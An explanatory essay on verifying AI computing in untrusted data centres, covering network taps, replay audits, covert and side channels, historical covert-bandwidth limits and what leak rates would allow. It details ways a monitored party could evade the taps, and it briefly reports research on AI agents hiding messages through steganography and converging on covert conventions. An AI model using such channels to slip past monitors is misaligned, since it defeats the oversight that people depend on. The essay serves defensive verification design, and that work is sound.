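# How much covert communication to tolerate when verifying AI computing in untrusted data centres

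## What is being verified, and where information can leak

AI compute verification means checking claims about what a data centre's computers have done. Researchers are developing it mainly for international agreements in which rival states accept limits on how they build or use AI, and each wants evidence that the others comply. Some proposals rely on monitoring the cables into and out of the machines. Such a scheme fails if the computers can pass results out by a route that nobody monitors, so its designers must decide how much hidden communication it can tolerate.

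*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists rules that the United States and China might plausibly discuss. Developers would report AI systems during and after training and deploy only approved models, even inside their own organisations. Nobody would use those models for forbidden purposes such as covert influence campaigns. Cankaya argues that totals, such as the overall amount of computation that went into a model, are not enough to judge compliance with rules like these, and so asks for evidence on every individual job. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, describes a narrower goal that has recently gained support, which is to establish that monitored chips run only inference (running a finished model rather than training a new one)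 and only with permitted models.

As of early December 2026, no agreement in force appears to use a scheme of this kind. In September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on risks and benefits (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). In November, according to the US Treasury Secretary, their presidents agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's account of that agreement includes no monitoring of data centres (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026), and neither side has explained how the understanding will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Verification between the two countries remains a research topic. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and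 colleagues, 2026), for instance, explores its possibilities and limits.

The technology isn't ready either. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) rates rules on data-centre computation as unverifiable today and verifiable after five years of serious effort. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting data centres down, and verification tools would allow them to switch back on, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, a survey by David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert.

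### One request, from tap to verdict

In this literature, the prover owns and runs the monitored computers and makes claims about their use, and the verifier checks those claims without trusting the prover or its hardware. Harack and colleagues point out that in a treaty between equals, each state would play both roles, proving its own compliance while checking the other's. As a worst case, Cankaya assumes that the prover and the verifier are each a government that colludes with all of its domestic companies and can call on the best hackers in the world.

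Suppose a customer sends a question to a chatbot running on a monitored pod, a group of server racks holding perhaps a few hundred AI chips. A perimeter surrounds the pod, and data may cross it only over monitored links. The question is part of the ingress, the traffic entering the perimeter. The answer is part of the egress, the traffic leaving it, and comes out as a stream of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The chips exchange far more data inside the perimeter, but no tap records it. The internal links are much faster, which makes them expensive to monitor, and they carry intermediate numbers that mean little on their own.

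A network tap, a device that copies traffic, sits on the link that crosses the perimeter. Its copy contains the question and the answer mixed with all the other traffic on the link, such as file transfers, administrators' login sessions and other customers' requests. Without sorting this traffic, the tap divides it into groups of packets and computes a hash of each group, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the data changes. The verifier receives only the hashes. Each hash is a commitment that fixes the record without revealing it, so the prover cannot later substitute a more innocent version. The prover keeps the plaintext, or the means to regenerate it exactly, and writes a manifest that lists which range of hashes belongs to which job.

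The prover also has to worry about leaks at this stage, because the tap, a device the verifier relies on, is handling the prover's confidential data. An optical splitter gives the prover a copy of everything the tap sends out, and the prover recomputes the hashes to confirm that the tap has sent nothing else. The tap does not send timestamps, because their last digits could carry stolen information. Instead, each side records when a hash arrives.

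Nothing more happens to most requests, but the verifier can challenge randomly chosen commitments at any later date. The prover must then feed the matching plaintext into an auditing environment, a set of sealed computers inside the prover's own facility. Cankaya recommends at least three separate clusters, built from different supply chains, so that the prover, the verifier and a third party each have one they trust. Each cluster checks that the plaintext produces the committed hashes. It also reassembles the question and the answer.

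The auditing environment then runs the claimed model on the question again and checks whether it gives the recorded answer. AI chips round their arithmetic, and the order of operations affects the rounding. To make an exact match possible, the prover therefore also has to declare the type of chip, the model's weights (the numbers that define it), the software versions, how the work was split across chips and how many requests the chips processed together. The heavy computation can run on ordinary, untrusted AI chips. A small trusted computer sends them the inputs, withholds the recorded answer and makes the comparison itself. Without access to that answer, a compromised chip can pass only by doing the computation correctly.

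Once the replay has confirmed what the job was, screening software checks whether the model is on the approved list and whether the content shows a forbidden use. The clusters compare verdicts, and a result leaves the environment only if the verdicts agree. By default, the result would contain very little, perhaps just the challenged hashes for which the software found no problem.

The process can also stop early. If the prover cannot produce a record, or produces one that doesn't match its hash, it fails the challenge outright. A replay that gives a different answer is harder to interpret, because the prover may have lied about the job, declared the wrong technical details or had an ordinary malfunction. If the clusters disagree, nothing leaves and an investigation begins. Cankaya leaves the form of that investigation open because it is partly a political matter.

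All of this is still a design, which Cankaya published as a draft to attract corrections. Several of its parts are familiar, such as network taps, which stock exchanges and telephone companies already use. The least certain part is probably the premise that replay can account for all, or almost all, of the egress. Much of the traffic on such a link has nothing to do with inference, and Cankaya asks readers how fully the prover can realistically be required to explain it. The answer matters for any limit on hidden communication, because the prover can hide information in any bytes that nobody can recompute.

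### Why the scheme watches cables instead of trusting chips

A more direct solution would be a chip that reports accurately on its own work. Cankaya advises giving this low priority, arguing that neither rival could be sure such a chip was reliable. Researchers have sabotaged chips by altering only the distribution of chemical impurities in the silicon, which adds no circuitry, leaves the layout unchanged and is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. According to Cankaya, nuclear arms control researchers failed over three decades to build mutually trusted electronics more complex than extremely minimal chips. New AI hardware also takes years to arrive, whereas taps could be added to existing data centres.

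Monitoring communication avoids the problem. The chips may contain hidden functions, but a secret computation is of little use to the prover until its result reaches somebody. Both sides then need to inspect only a few simple parts. An optical splitter, for example, can consist of two glass fibres fused together. It has no logic to corrupt, and an inspector can examine it under a microscope.

The drawback of this approach is that it depends heavily on the perimeter. The taps must intercept all or almost all communication with the AI chips, according to MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), which surveys ways to bypass the taps. Tapping every official cable is not enough if a transmitter inside a server can reach a receiver in the next room.

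### Covert channels and how to measure them

A covert channel is any way of passing information that the verification scheme does not record or cannot explain. For example, a traveller might arrange to tell his family he has arrived by letting their phone ring once and hanging up. The family gets the message, but the phone company's bill shows no conversation.

A side channel is a covert channel that uses a physical effect outside the permitted links. Someone who taps on a heating pipe to signal to the flat upstairs is using one. In a data centre the medium could be radio waves, sound, vibration in the racks, electrical signals on the power cables or the cooling water, and the sender could be a device that the prover has hidden inside a server. (Security researchers often reserve the term for accidental leaks. In this setting the deliberate ones matter most.)

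Steganography means hiding information inside permitted messages, as when the first letters of the lines in a friendly note spell out a second message. The hidden information passes through the tap, which hashes it faithfully, but nobody recognises it. A prover could hide information in small choices of wording in a model's answers, or in the headers of network packets. The gaps between packets can also carry a message, and hashes of the packets' contents do not capture timing. One remedy is an active warden, a device on the link that rewrites and re-times the traffic to remove such signals.

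The usual measure of all these channels is covert bandwidth, the number of bits per second that can pass through them. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A page of plain text holds about 3,000 characters, or 24,000 bits at eight bits per character. A channel of 1,000 bits per second could carry that page in 24 seconds and a three-megabyte photograph in about 6.7 hours.

Every channel also has a capacity, the highest rate at which it can carry information reliably, given its noise. Two people talking across a loud bar can still communicate, but they have to slow down and repeat themselves, and the louder the music the slower they must go. For a physical channel, MIRI uses a standard formula from information theory, the Shannon–Hartley theorem:

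C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the capacity in bits per second. B is the width of the frequency band in hertz, which determines how many separate pulses the sender can transmit each second. S/N is the signal's power divided by the noise's, which determines how many signal strengths the receiver can tell apart in one pulse. If signal and noise are equally strong, the logarithm equals 1, and a band 1,000 hertz wide carries at most 1,000 bits per second. If the noise is a hundred times stronger than the signal, the same band carries at most about 14 bits per second.

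This ceiling is useful to a verifier because it holds however clever the sender's coding is, and nobody can be sure what a rival intelligence service knows how to do. But the result is only as accurate as the formula's inputs, and the verifier has to estimate how strong a signal the prover could send without setting off a sensor. Steganography requires a different calculation, based on how much choice the rules leave the sender. If the replay would accept either of two outputs, the server's choice between them can carry one bit.

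### Two leaks, with different victims

Information can escape from this system in two directions that are easy to confuse, and they call for very different limits.

One leak runs from the monitored machines to the prover's own people. It harms the verifier, even though the data already belong to the prover, because the prover can use the chips for undeclared work and collect the results. Traffic in the other direction also matters, since hidden work needs instructions and sometimes data. Cankaya considers the use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose the hardest violation to catch, because nothing about the model itself looks wrong. MIRI would tolerate single-digit kilobits per second of possible leakage here in exchange for cheaper defences.

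The prover's secrets can also leak to the verifier. Taps and auditing computers handle customer data, source code and model weights, and a dishonest verifier could build them to smuggle some of this out. Cankaya considers a leak of even a few bits potentially serious in the auditing environment, and tolerates practically none there. This standard is easier to meet in an installation that might fill three racks than in a whole data centre.

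### What the scheme takes for granted

Cankaya and MIRI both model the dishonest party as a covert adversary, which agrees to the monitoring and will exploit any gap it finds, but won't cheat where the risk of detection is high. Random checks can therefore deter it without catching every violation. They would do much less against a state that was ready to break the agreement openly.

The design also assumes a guarded building. Guards or cameras monitor who enters the data centre, which devices they touch, the cabling of the taps and the ground outside. Sensors check for suspicious radio and acoustic signals. Inspectors make unannounced visits to check random samples of equipment, and may take some of it apart. Even after inspection, each side distrusts any chip it did not make at home. These are substantial demands on a rival's most valuable facilities. Cankaya does not expect tamper-evident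 seals or similar devices to replace physical monitoring soon.

The last assumption is that the prover has no large undeclared data centres, since taps reveal nothing about a building that the verifier has never heard of. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat the search for such sites as a separate task from accounting for the known ones. They describe six largely independent layers of verification:

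- security features built into AI chips
- network taps
- analog sensors that record quantities such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

The scheme traced above belongs mostly to the network-tap layer, and the three layers that rely on people can help to find hidden sites. Baker and colleagues caution that many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested, and that it is unclear how well the human layers would work. It is also uncertain how large a site would have to be to matter. Harack and colleagues plan for a future in which developers can spread the training of a large model over many places with little loss of efficiency. The verifier would then have to account for small data centres as well as large ones.

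## Whether to aim for zero

Anyone setting a limit on covert bandwidth must first decide whether it should be zero. A limit of zero is simple to write into an agreement and leaves the parties no number to negotiate. But it would be very hard to meet, and a verifier could confirm it only with a complete list of the ways information can escape.

MIRI makes the main case for a nonzero limit. It would tolerate single-digit kilobits per second, which is what a perfect sender and receiver could achieve, and real equipment would achieve less. At such rates, the prover could not spread an ordinary training run across the perimeter, because the usual method gives each group of chips a copy of the model and requires the groups to combine large updates at every step. MIRI considers the rate borderline useless for spreading inference across the perimeter, and copying out the weights of even a mid-sized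 model would take years.

Tolerating some leakage saves money because the slowest channels are the hardest to close. Security researchers have sent 40 bits per second out of a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves, by varying a processor's workload to change the magnetic field around the chip. Slowly changing magnetic fields pass through metal that stops faster signals. A verifier aiming for zero has to deal with both this channel and heat, which a verifier who tolerates a few kilobits can ignore. MIRI estimates that the parts for its tolerant design would cost under 1% of the price of the computers inside. It gives no matching figure for a zero-leakage design, so the size of the saving is a judgement based on three weeks of desk research, without a prototype.

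MIRI's other argument is that a prover under an agreement loses if the verifier catches it once, whereas a company defending its secrets loses if an attacker gets in once. The limit therefore doesn't have to make hidden communication impossible, as long as it keeps the rewards too small to justify the risk.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, go further and call it "likely futile" to try to stop even single bits. They design a gateway for the permitted cables but expect some covert channels to survive it, including one that uses hardware failures. Hardware sometimes fails and cuts a model's answer short. A prover who fakes a failure can choose where the answer stops, and if answers run to 8,000 tokens, that choice carries about 13 bits (log₂ 8,000). A cluster of 200,000 chips might have 96 genuine failures a day,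 so a prover who faked no more than that could send roughly 1,000 bits a day. The gateway could add false failures of its own to obscure the message, but removing this channel altogether would require hardware that never fails.

Cankaya and colleagues don't regard such a trickle as harmless. In their view, the remaining danger is a hidden computation that signals only a small result. They would address it by checking how the chips spend their time, instead of restricting the channel further. They leave it to future research to determine which workloads could do serious damage with very little output, and the case against a rate limit largely depends on the answer.

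### When a few bits are enough

Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, argues that a limit on leakage need not limit harm. The argument is conceptual and includes no new experiments. It starts from a problem that Lampson (1973) posed in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. A customer gives confidential data to someone else's program, which does its work and sends its owner a copy of the bill. The customer wants to be sure that the owner learns nothing more, but the program can hide data in the bill, for instance in the last digits of the amount.

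If the customer can check only that the bill looks plausible, a few bits can always get through. An ordinary program has no particular reason to leak the most damaging part of the record, unless its owner wrote it to do so. A strategic sender works out which fact would do the most harm, such as whether the customer is likely to default on a loan, and uses the whole channel to send it. If the receiver already expects the sender to choose that fact, the bill needs to carry only a yes or a no, so narrowing the channel achieves almost nothing as long as one bit still gets through.

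Schroeder de Witt accepts that capacity limits do what they promise, which is to cap the information that escapes. To conclude that they also cap the harm, the defender must establish at least one of the following:

- The sender is not strategic.
- The two ends lack the shared knowledge they would need to settle on a harmful fact.
- The remaining capacity is smaller than the information contained in the most harmful fact.

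A verifier of AI computing can't count on the sender being naive or on the sender and receiver lacking shared knowledge. The prover is both sender and receiver, and may be a government with an excellent intelligence service. It can agree on a code in advance and load it into the machines before monitoring begins. The only protection left is the size of the harmful message.

Sometimes the useful output is tiny, however much computing produced it. A hidden job that screened a million candidate compounds could identify the best one in 20 bits, if sender and receiver had numbered the list in the same way. A secret test of a new training method might only have to report whether the method worked. Cankaya and colleagues hold that practically all meaningful output is far too large for a very slow channel. This is plausible for model weights, software and long documents, but they don't survey the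 possible workloads, and examples like the two above look like exceptions.

Schroeder de Witt writes about learnt strategic agents, AI systems that acquire their behaviour through training and can reason about what to send. Nobody can write a complete specification of such an agent and certify that it contains no hidden channel. Agents that learn together may also settle on one of many possible conventions, and an outsider can't predict which. The supporting evidence is still preliminary. Language models have managed simple forms of steganography, and in coordination games they tend to converge on the same obvious choices.

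Little of this is essential in a data centre, because the prover's engineers can supply the strategy themselves. Other differences favour the verifier. Schroeder de Witt assumes an observer who cannot reproduce what the agents send, whereas replay is meant to reproduce a model's answers. The channels in the argument are undetectable to someone who only watches. No known scheme offers a principled guarantee against an active warden, who can also alter messages, although agents could resend any that arrived damaged.

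The most important difference is that the customer is harmed by the disclosure of a secret that existed before the program ran, whereas in a data centre the harm is the undeclared work itself, which takes chips, electricity and time. The verifier can therefore try to prevent a 20-bit result by limiting the computing that could produce it.

The argument applies much better to leaks in the opposite direction, from the auditing computers to the verifier, because there the secret already exists and disclosing it is the harm.

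### How computer security made the choice

Lampson first considered preventing all leaks by forbidding a program to call any other program, but he dismissed this rule as quite impractical. Useful programs need the operating system. Sharing a machine also creates a channel, because a program can switch between heavy calculation and heavy disk use to slow other programs down in a pattern they can read. With suitable coding, any effect above zero, however faint, will get the message through, though it may travel very slowly.

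His remedy, which he called masking, was to let the customer determine everything the program puts into such channels. The customer works out the bill from published prices, and the owner can only accept or refuse the job. The operating system makes the program's visible effect on the machine match the customer's specification, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk accesses. Exact replay of a model's answers relies on a similar idea, since a sender who must produce one particular output cannot hide a message in the choice of output.

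Lampson admitted that enforcement might be expensive, and suggested limiting the channels' capacity as a cheaper alternative for a customer willing to accept some leakage. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in 1975 that closing the covert channels seemed to impose an unreasonable performance penalty.

A limit on capacity is useful only if someone can measure that capacity. Millen (1987) observed that one family of security models could show whether information flowed but not how fast, and so treated all leaks alike, whatever their size. He used Shannon's information theory to calculate the rate.

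The US Department of Defense had already put numbers on the problem. They appear in the Orange Book, its standard for evaluating secure computers and a volume in the Department of Defense Computer Security Center's *DoD Rainbow Series* (1985). The numbers applied to machines that held material at several levels of classification. The fear was that a hostile program with access to Top Secret files would signal to another program whose user lacked that clearance. The Orange Book's guideline ran roughly as follows:

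- A channel above 100 bits per second counted as "high". Many terminals of the time ran at about this speed, and it seemed wrong to call a computer secure if it could leak as fast as a common device could display text.
- A channel below 1 bit per second was acceptable in most settings, given what it might cost to slow it further.
- Wherever possible, the system should be able to record the use of any channel that might exceed 0.1 bits per second.

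In the official companion volume, *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, Gligor (1993) conceded that no specific policy justified the two lower figures. He thought 10,000 bits per second acceptable, for example, on a computer that processes up to 10,000 classified satellite images of about two million bits each (512 × 512 points of 8 bits). A channel of that speed would leak one image in about 200 seconds and 18 in an hour, less than 0.2% of the collection. To leak more, someone would have to keep the channel open for so long that an audit would very probably detect it.

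His other example was a computer that generates 64-bit encryption keys, each valid for an eight-hour session. A channel of only 0.1 bits per second would leak a key in less than 11 minutes, and an audit might well miss it. He proposed a limit of 0.002 bits per second, so that each key would expire before all of it had leaked. The limits in his two examples differ by a factor of five million. Gligor concluded that the officials who approve a system for use should set its limits according to the threats it will face.

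The Orange Book's thresholds were meant to protect short secrets already inside the machine from programs without special privileges, on computers with trustworthy administrators. Gligor excluded channels that only administrators could use, because administrators have easier ways to leak secrets. In AI verification, the prover is the administrator and also owns the building. The thresholds also apply to each channel separately. Gligor advised evaluators to consider channels working together, although the Orange Book did not require it. A prover with hundreds of cables could run many slow channels at once, so a limit for a data centre has to cover all of them combined.

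For AI, the old figures can be too strict or too loose. A limit of one bit per second is far stricter than necessary to stop the export of model weights. But it still allows 86,400 bits a day, or between three and four pages of text, which is more than enough to send an encryption key or the number that identifies a compound.

The Rainbow Series was withdrawn on 1 January 2000 and is now only of historical interest. NIST, the US standards agency, last revised its catalogue of safeguards, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), in August 2025. The catalogue has each organisation set its own maximum bandwidth for covert channels, as the text reproduced in myctrl.tools' *SC-31(2) Maximum Bandwidth* shows. According to the accompanying guidance, covert channels usually cannot be completely eliminated without a significant loss of performance. Computer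 security thus abandoned zero as a general requirement, and later abandoned a single limit for everyone.

### Why a rate is not enough

A limit stated only in bits per second has another weakness, which Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, demonstrated with a simple example. Imagine a channel without noise that sends one bit at a time and takes twice as long for each bit as for the one before. The first bit takes 1 tick of the clock, the second 2, the third 4, and so on. Sending n bits takes

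1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1 ticks.

Capacity is a long-run average, so a channel with zero capacity can still deliver a short message. The average here is n / (2ⁿ − 1), which approaches zero as n grows, yet the channel delivers any four-bit message perfectly in 15 ticks. A channel that sent 100 bits in its first tick and only noise afterwards would also have zero capacity. A data centre could produce something similar with a single event, such as a pod going offline at a prearranged hour.

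Moskowitz and Kang therefore proposed a "small message criterion", to apply alongside a limit on capacity. It specifies the length of the message in bits, the time in which it escapes, and the fidelity with which it arrives. Such a rule might forbid a ten-bit message from escaping within a week at better than a stated accuracy. Fidelity matters because some secrets are still useful when they arrive with errors. A blurred photograph may still show a missile site, but an encryption key with several wrong digits may be useless. Moskowitz and Kang left the values to whoever sets the limit.

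They also showed how quickly the overhead of suppressing a channel can rise. In one example, 15 users of a database vote on every update and any one of them can block it, so a hostile user can signal by blocking. The system can drown out the signal by making every user block at random with probability p. An honest update then needs 1/(1 − p)¹⁵ attempts on average, which is about five when p is 10% and about 210 when p is 30%.

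The trade-off isn't always so harsh. Their "pump", a buffer that passes messages from a less secret computer to a more secret one, returns its acknowledgements after partly random delays. This disrupts timing signals and doesn't reduce performance when the two computers work at about the same speed. Even so, they expected that practical high-security systems would always have some covert channels.

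### Where zero makes sense

Whether to aim for zero depends largely on how large a message must be to be useful. If the violation requires bulk data, such as stolen weights or training spread over several sites, a nonzero limit is better, because blocking the last few bits would add a great deal to the cost without reducing the threat. If the useful result fits into a few dozen bits, tightening the limit hardly helps. A 20-bit message takes four milliseconds at 5,000 bits per second and four seconds at 5 bits per second, so even a thousandfold tighter limit would leave the prover no worse off. Only a true zero would stop such a message, and nobody has shown how to achieve that in a data centre that still serves customers. For these workloads, the verifier has to limit the hidden computing itself.

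Time matters too, because even a slow leak adds up. A channel of 1,000 bits per second carries almost four gigabytes in a year. Gligor could tolerate a slow leak of session keys because they soon became worthless, but the weights of a strong model may stay valuable for months. An agreement meant to last for years should therefore limit the total leaked over a stated period as well as the rate. The verifier can also limit the time available for a leak. MIRI suggests wiping the machines' memory at intervals, which would destroy any hidden result not yet sent out.

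The case for tolerance is also stronger if detection has consequences, because a prover who fears being caught may not use a channel even if it is open. Lampson pointed out that customers generally see no sign of a leak. If they don't know about it, they can't punish anyone, and only the channel's physical capacity limits how much leaks.

This deterrent is weakest for small messages. Smuggling out model weights takes months, which gives sensors time to detect it, but sending 20 bits may take only seconds. Monitoring the channel is therefore most likely to miss the same small results that a rate limit lets through, although the computation behind them may run for weeks and leave other evidence. If the prover would accept being caught in return for one decisive result, the verifier has to judge the limit solely by what could physically get through.

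## What a violator could do with a given bandwidth

A limit in bits per second means little until someone works out what those bits could carry. The table below does this for four violations, using one example of each:

- Moving a model out of the perimeter, or an unapproved one in. The example has 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each, which makes 560 billion bits.
- Synchronising training between perimeters. The example is a single compressed update from Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model that independent contributors trained over the internet. It comes to 15.75 billion bits.
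- Sending out text answers. Seventeen bits can pick one token from a vocabulary of 131,072 (2¹⁷), so a day's text is the rate × 86,400 seconds ÷ 17.
- Signalling a short result of 20 bits, enough to pick one candidate out of a million.

| Covert bandwidth | Move the 70B model | Send one training update | Text per day | Signal 20 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit/s | 17,700 years | 500 years | 5,000 tokens | 20 seconds |
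| 100 bit/s | 177 years | 5 years | 510,000 tokens | 0.2 seconds |
| 1 kbit/s | 18 years | 6 months | 5 million tokens | 0.02 seconds |
| 5 kbit/s | 3.5 years | 36 days | 25 million tokens | 0.004 seconds |
| 100 kbit/s | 65 days | 44 hours | 510 million tokens | under a millisecond |
| 1 Mbit/s | 6.5 days | 4.4 hours | 5 billion tokens | under a millisecond |
| 1.7 Mbit/s | 3.8 days | 2.6 hours | 8.6 billion tokens | under a millisecond |
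| 10 Mbit/s | 16 hours | 26 minutes | 51 billion tokens | under a millisecond |
| 100 Mbit/s | 1.6 hours | 2.6 minutes | 510 billion tokens | under a millisecond |

These figures assume that the channel always runs at full capacity, and a real one would be slower. But storing the weights at 4 bits each would halve the times in the second column, and text compresses to well below 17 bits per token if both ends use the same language model to predict it.

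### Hidden inference at 5 kbit/s

Whether such rates are really "borderline useless" for covert distributed inference, as MIRI puts it, depends on what "distributed" means.

Suppose the violator splits one model between two perimeters, with some layers in each. For every token, the first group of chips must send the second a row of intermediate numbers, which in Covenant-72B has 8,192 entries, or 131,072 bits at 16 bits each. At 5 kbit/s, sending this would take 26 seconds per token, or over three and a half hours for a 500-token answer. MIRI's description fits this case well.

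But a violator has little reason to split the model. MIRI notes that a modern server rack has enough memory for more than two copies of even the largest models, so the whole model can run inside one perimeter and only the question and the answer have to cross it. Each finished token takes 17 bits, compared with 131,072 bits per token when the model is split. The same 5 kbit/s can therefore carry 432 million bits a day, or about 25 million tokens. That is enough to supply a covert influence campaign with half a million 50-token social media posts a day.

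25 million tokens a day is very little compared with what the chips can produce. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) puts the throughput of DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model, at around 10,000 tokens per second per chip or lower. At 10,000 tokens per second, MIRI's example perimeter of 576 chips could generate about 500 billion tokens a day, and the covert channel could carry one in 20,000 of them. That is far too few to run a secret chatbot for the public.

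This bandwidth could be plenty for an AI agent that works for a long time and then reports briefly. If each job used 20 million tokens of reasoning to produce a 1,000-token report, perhaps on a software vulnerability, the unit could run 25,000 jobs a day with every chip busy and send out every report. The instructions would also have to get in, but they could be just as short.

So "borderline useless" is too optimistic as a general description of hidden inference at this rate. It is accurate if the violator needs most of the text that the chips generate, but not if a small part of that text is enough. To make text answers scarce, a verifier would have to reduce the bandwidth to about 1 bit per second, which MIRI's cheaper defences are not designed to do.

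### One unit or the whole building

MIRI's example draws a perimeter around eight racks of 72 chips. A data centre with 200,000 chips would contain about 347 such units. If each leaks 5 kbit/s, the building leaks

347 × 5,000 = 1.7 million bits per second.

If every unit sends a different slice of the 70-billion-parameter model, the whole model leaves the building in about four days instead of three and a half years. The building could also send out 8.6 billion tokens of text a day. A limit of 5 kbit/s is therefore much stricter when it applies to the whole facility than when it applies to each unit. To limit the entire building to 5 kbit/s, the verifier would have to limit each unit to about 14 bits per second.

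Smaller perimeters increase the building's total leakage if the allowance for each stays the same. MIRI points out one benefit of smaller perimeters, which is that fewer chips can communicate with each other unmonitored. But perimeters around single racks would give the building 2,778 channels, which together would leak about 14 Mbit/s, enough to move the model in 11 hours.

The leaks add up in this way only if the signals leave the data centre. A radio signal between two racks can help them work together, but it takes nothing out of the building. MIRI therefore treats the data centre's edge as the largest perimeter, with smaller ones inside it. For moving weights or text out, the verifier should look at the total crossing the outer edge. For training spread over several units, the rate of each unit matters more, because each unit must send its own full update and cannot split it with its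 neighbours.

The idea of using a model's size as a defence comes from AI companies' efforts to prevent theft of their models' weights. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, Greenblatt proposed limits on outgoing traffic in 2024, and in 2025 Anthropic included them in ASL-3, its tier of security measures for more capable models. Such limits can work because a frontier model takes up hundreds of gigabytes, while the answers customers receive are short. A company protecting its own weights can count all the traffic leaving its premises, using equipment it controls. A verifier cannot count all the traffic and does not control the equipment, and the party moving the weights may be their owner, who wants to use a secretly trained model elsewhere.

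A model's large size is still a good defence against covertly sending it out, if the verifier applies the bandwidth limit to the right boundary. Sending out a model with a trillion 8-bit parameters would take 51 years at 5 kbit/s, but less than two months at 1.7 Mbit/s.

### Training over a thin link

In conventional training, the copies of a model combine their gradients at every step. Gradients are lists with one number per parameter, showing how to adjust it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin calculate that one set of gradients for DeepSeek-R1 takes up 1.34 terabytes, and that the copies exchange a set roughly every 10 seconds. They estimate that training needs about 100,000 times as much traffic as inference.

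Training a 671-billion-parameter model in the conventional way over a connection with a typical home upload speed of 60 Mbit/s would take about 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", is the best-known way round the problem. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, describe the procedure:

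1. Several groups of chips start from the same weights, θ.
2. Each group m trains alone for H steps on its own data and arrives at new weights, θₘ.
3. Each group subtracts its new weights from the old ones. The difference, θ − θₘ, is its update.
4. The groups average their updates, treat the average as if it were a gradient, and all apply it before starting again.

This divides the total traffic by H. Epoch AI reports that the original DiLoCo experiments reached 500 steps between updates with little loss of quality. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, avoids peaks in traffic by sending different parts of the model at different times while training continues. Google's newest version also lets a group carry on when others are slow or have failed. With eight groups, a 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens averaged 69.8% on a set of text benchmarks, against 70.1% for conventional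 training, and the method performed about as well as conventional training in models of up to 9 billion parameters.

In simulation, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) needed 0.84 Gbit/s to train across eight data centres, compared with 198 Gbit/s for the conventional method. In a real run, Douillard's team trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. Even 0.84 Gbit/s is 168,000 times MIRI's 5 kbit/s.

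#### What Covenant-72B sent

The Covenant-72B run used SparseLoCo, which adds heavy compression to DiLoCo. Each group divides its update into blocks of 4,096 values and sends only the 64 largest in each block (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026, *Covenant-72B*). Each value sent takes 2 bits, plus 12 bits to give its position. The group stores most of what it left out and adds it to the next update, so that small changes aren't lost.

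The size of an update follows from these settings:

72 billion ÷ 64 × 14 bits = 15.75 billion bits, or about 2 gigabytes.

That is 146 times smaller than sending every value at 32 bits. Up to 20 groups took part at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, and they exchanged updates every 30 steps, or 20 minutes of computing. The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a conventional cluster on nearly twice as many tokens. It did somewhat worse on several other tests. The two models also differed in their training data, so the comparison is rough, but the method works at this size.

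Lidin and colleagues report that each exchange took 70 seconds with uploads capped at 110 Mbit/s, but uploading two gigabytes at that speed would take 143 seconds, so the real connections were probably faster. A verifier can more safely use the average egress, which is about 13 Mbit/s per group (15.75 billion bits every 20 minutes). Ingress is higher because each group downloads everyone else's updates.

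#### From eight chips to a monitored unit

MIRI's unit has 72 times as many chips as one of Covenant's groups, so it would finish the same 30 steps 72 times faster and would need about 950 Mbit/s. Larger batches would reduce the bandwidth needed, but beyond a certain size, increasing them further adds little to what the model learns.

At 5 kbit/s, an update takes 36 days to send. In that time, a unit of 576 B200 chips, working as efficiently as Covenant's groups did, could process about 2.2 trillion tokens. The entire Covenant run used 1.1 trillion, so the unit could train the whole model twice on its own before its first update arrived.

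The perimeter could not prevent one unit from training a model like Covenant-72B in about 18 days without communicating with anyone, provided that the training text was already inside or came in through permitted traffic. (Smuggling in 1.1 trillion tokens at 5 kbit/s would take 119 years.) Smuggling the model out would take more than three years, but the prover could use it inside and send out the answers. Frontier models require far more computing. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest models had used about a thousand times as much as the largest training runs over the internet, and a single unit would need roughly 50 years to train a model at that scale.

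#### How much lower could the traffic go?

Most research on low-communication training is aimed at ordinary internet connections. The experiments in *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), for example, assume links of 50 Mbit/s to 1 Gbit/s, at least 10,000 times faster than MIRI's limit. Few people have had a reason to attempt training at a few kilobits per second, so the lack of successful runs is only weak evidence that it can't be done.

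A violator could reduce traffic by making updates smaller or less frequent. *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026) reports that a single compression method can shrink updates by at most about 64-fold without loss of quality. When links are slow, it recommends combining compression with 50 to 500 steps between updates, and says quality must be checked again at the chosen interval.

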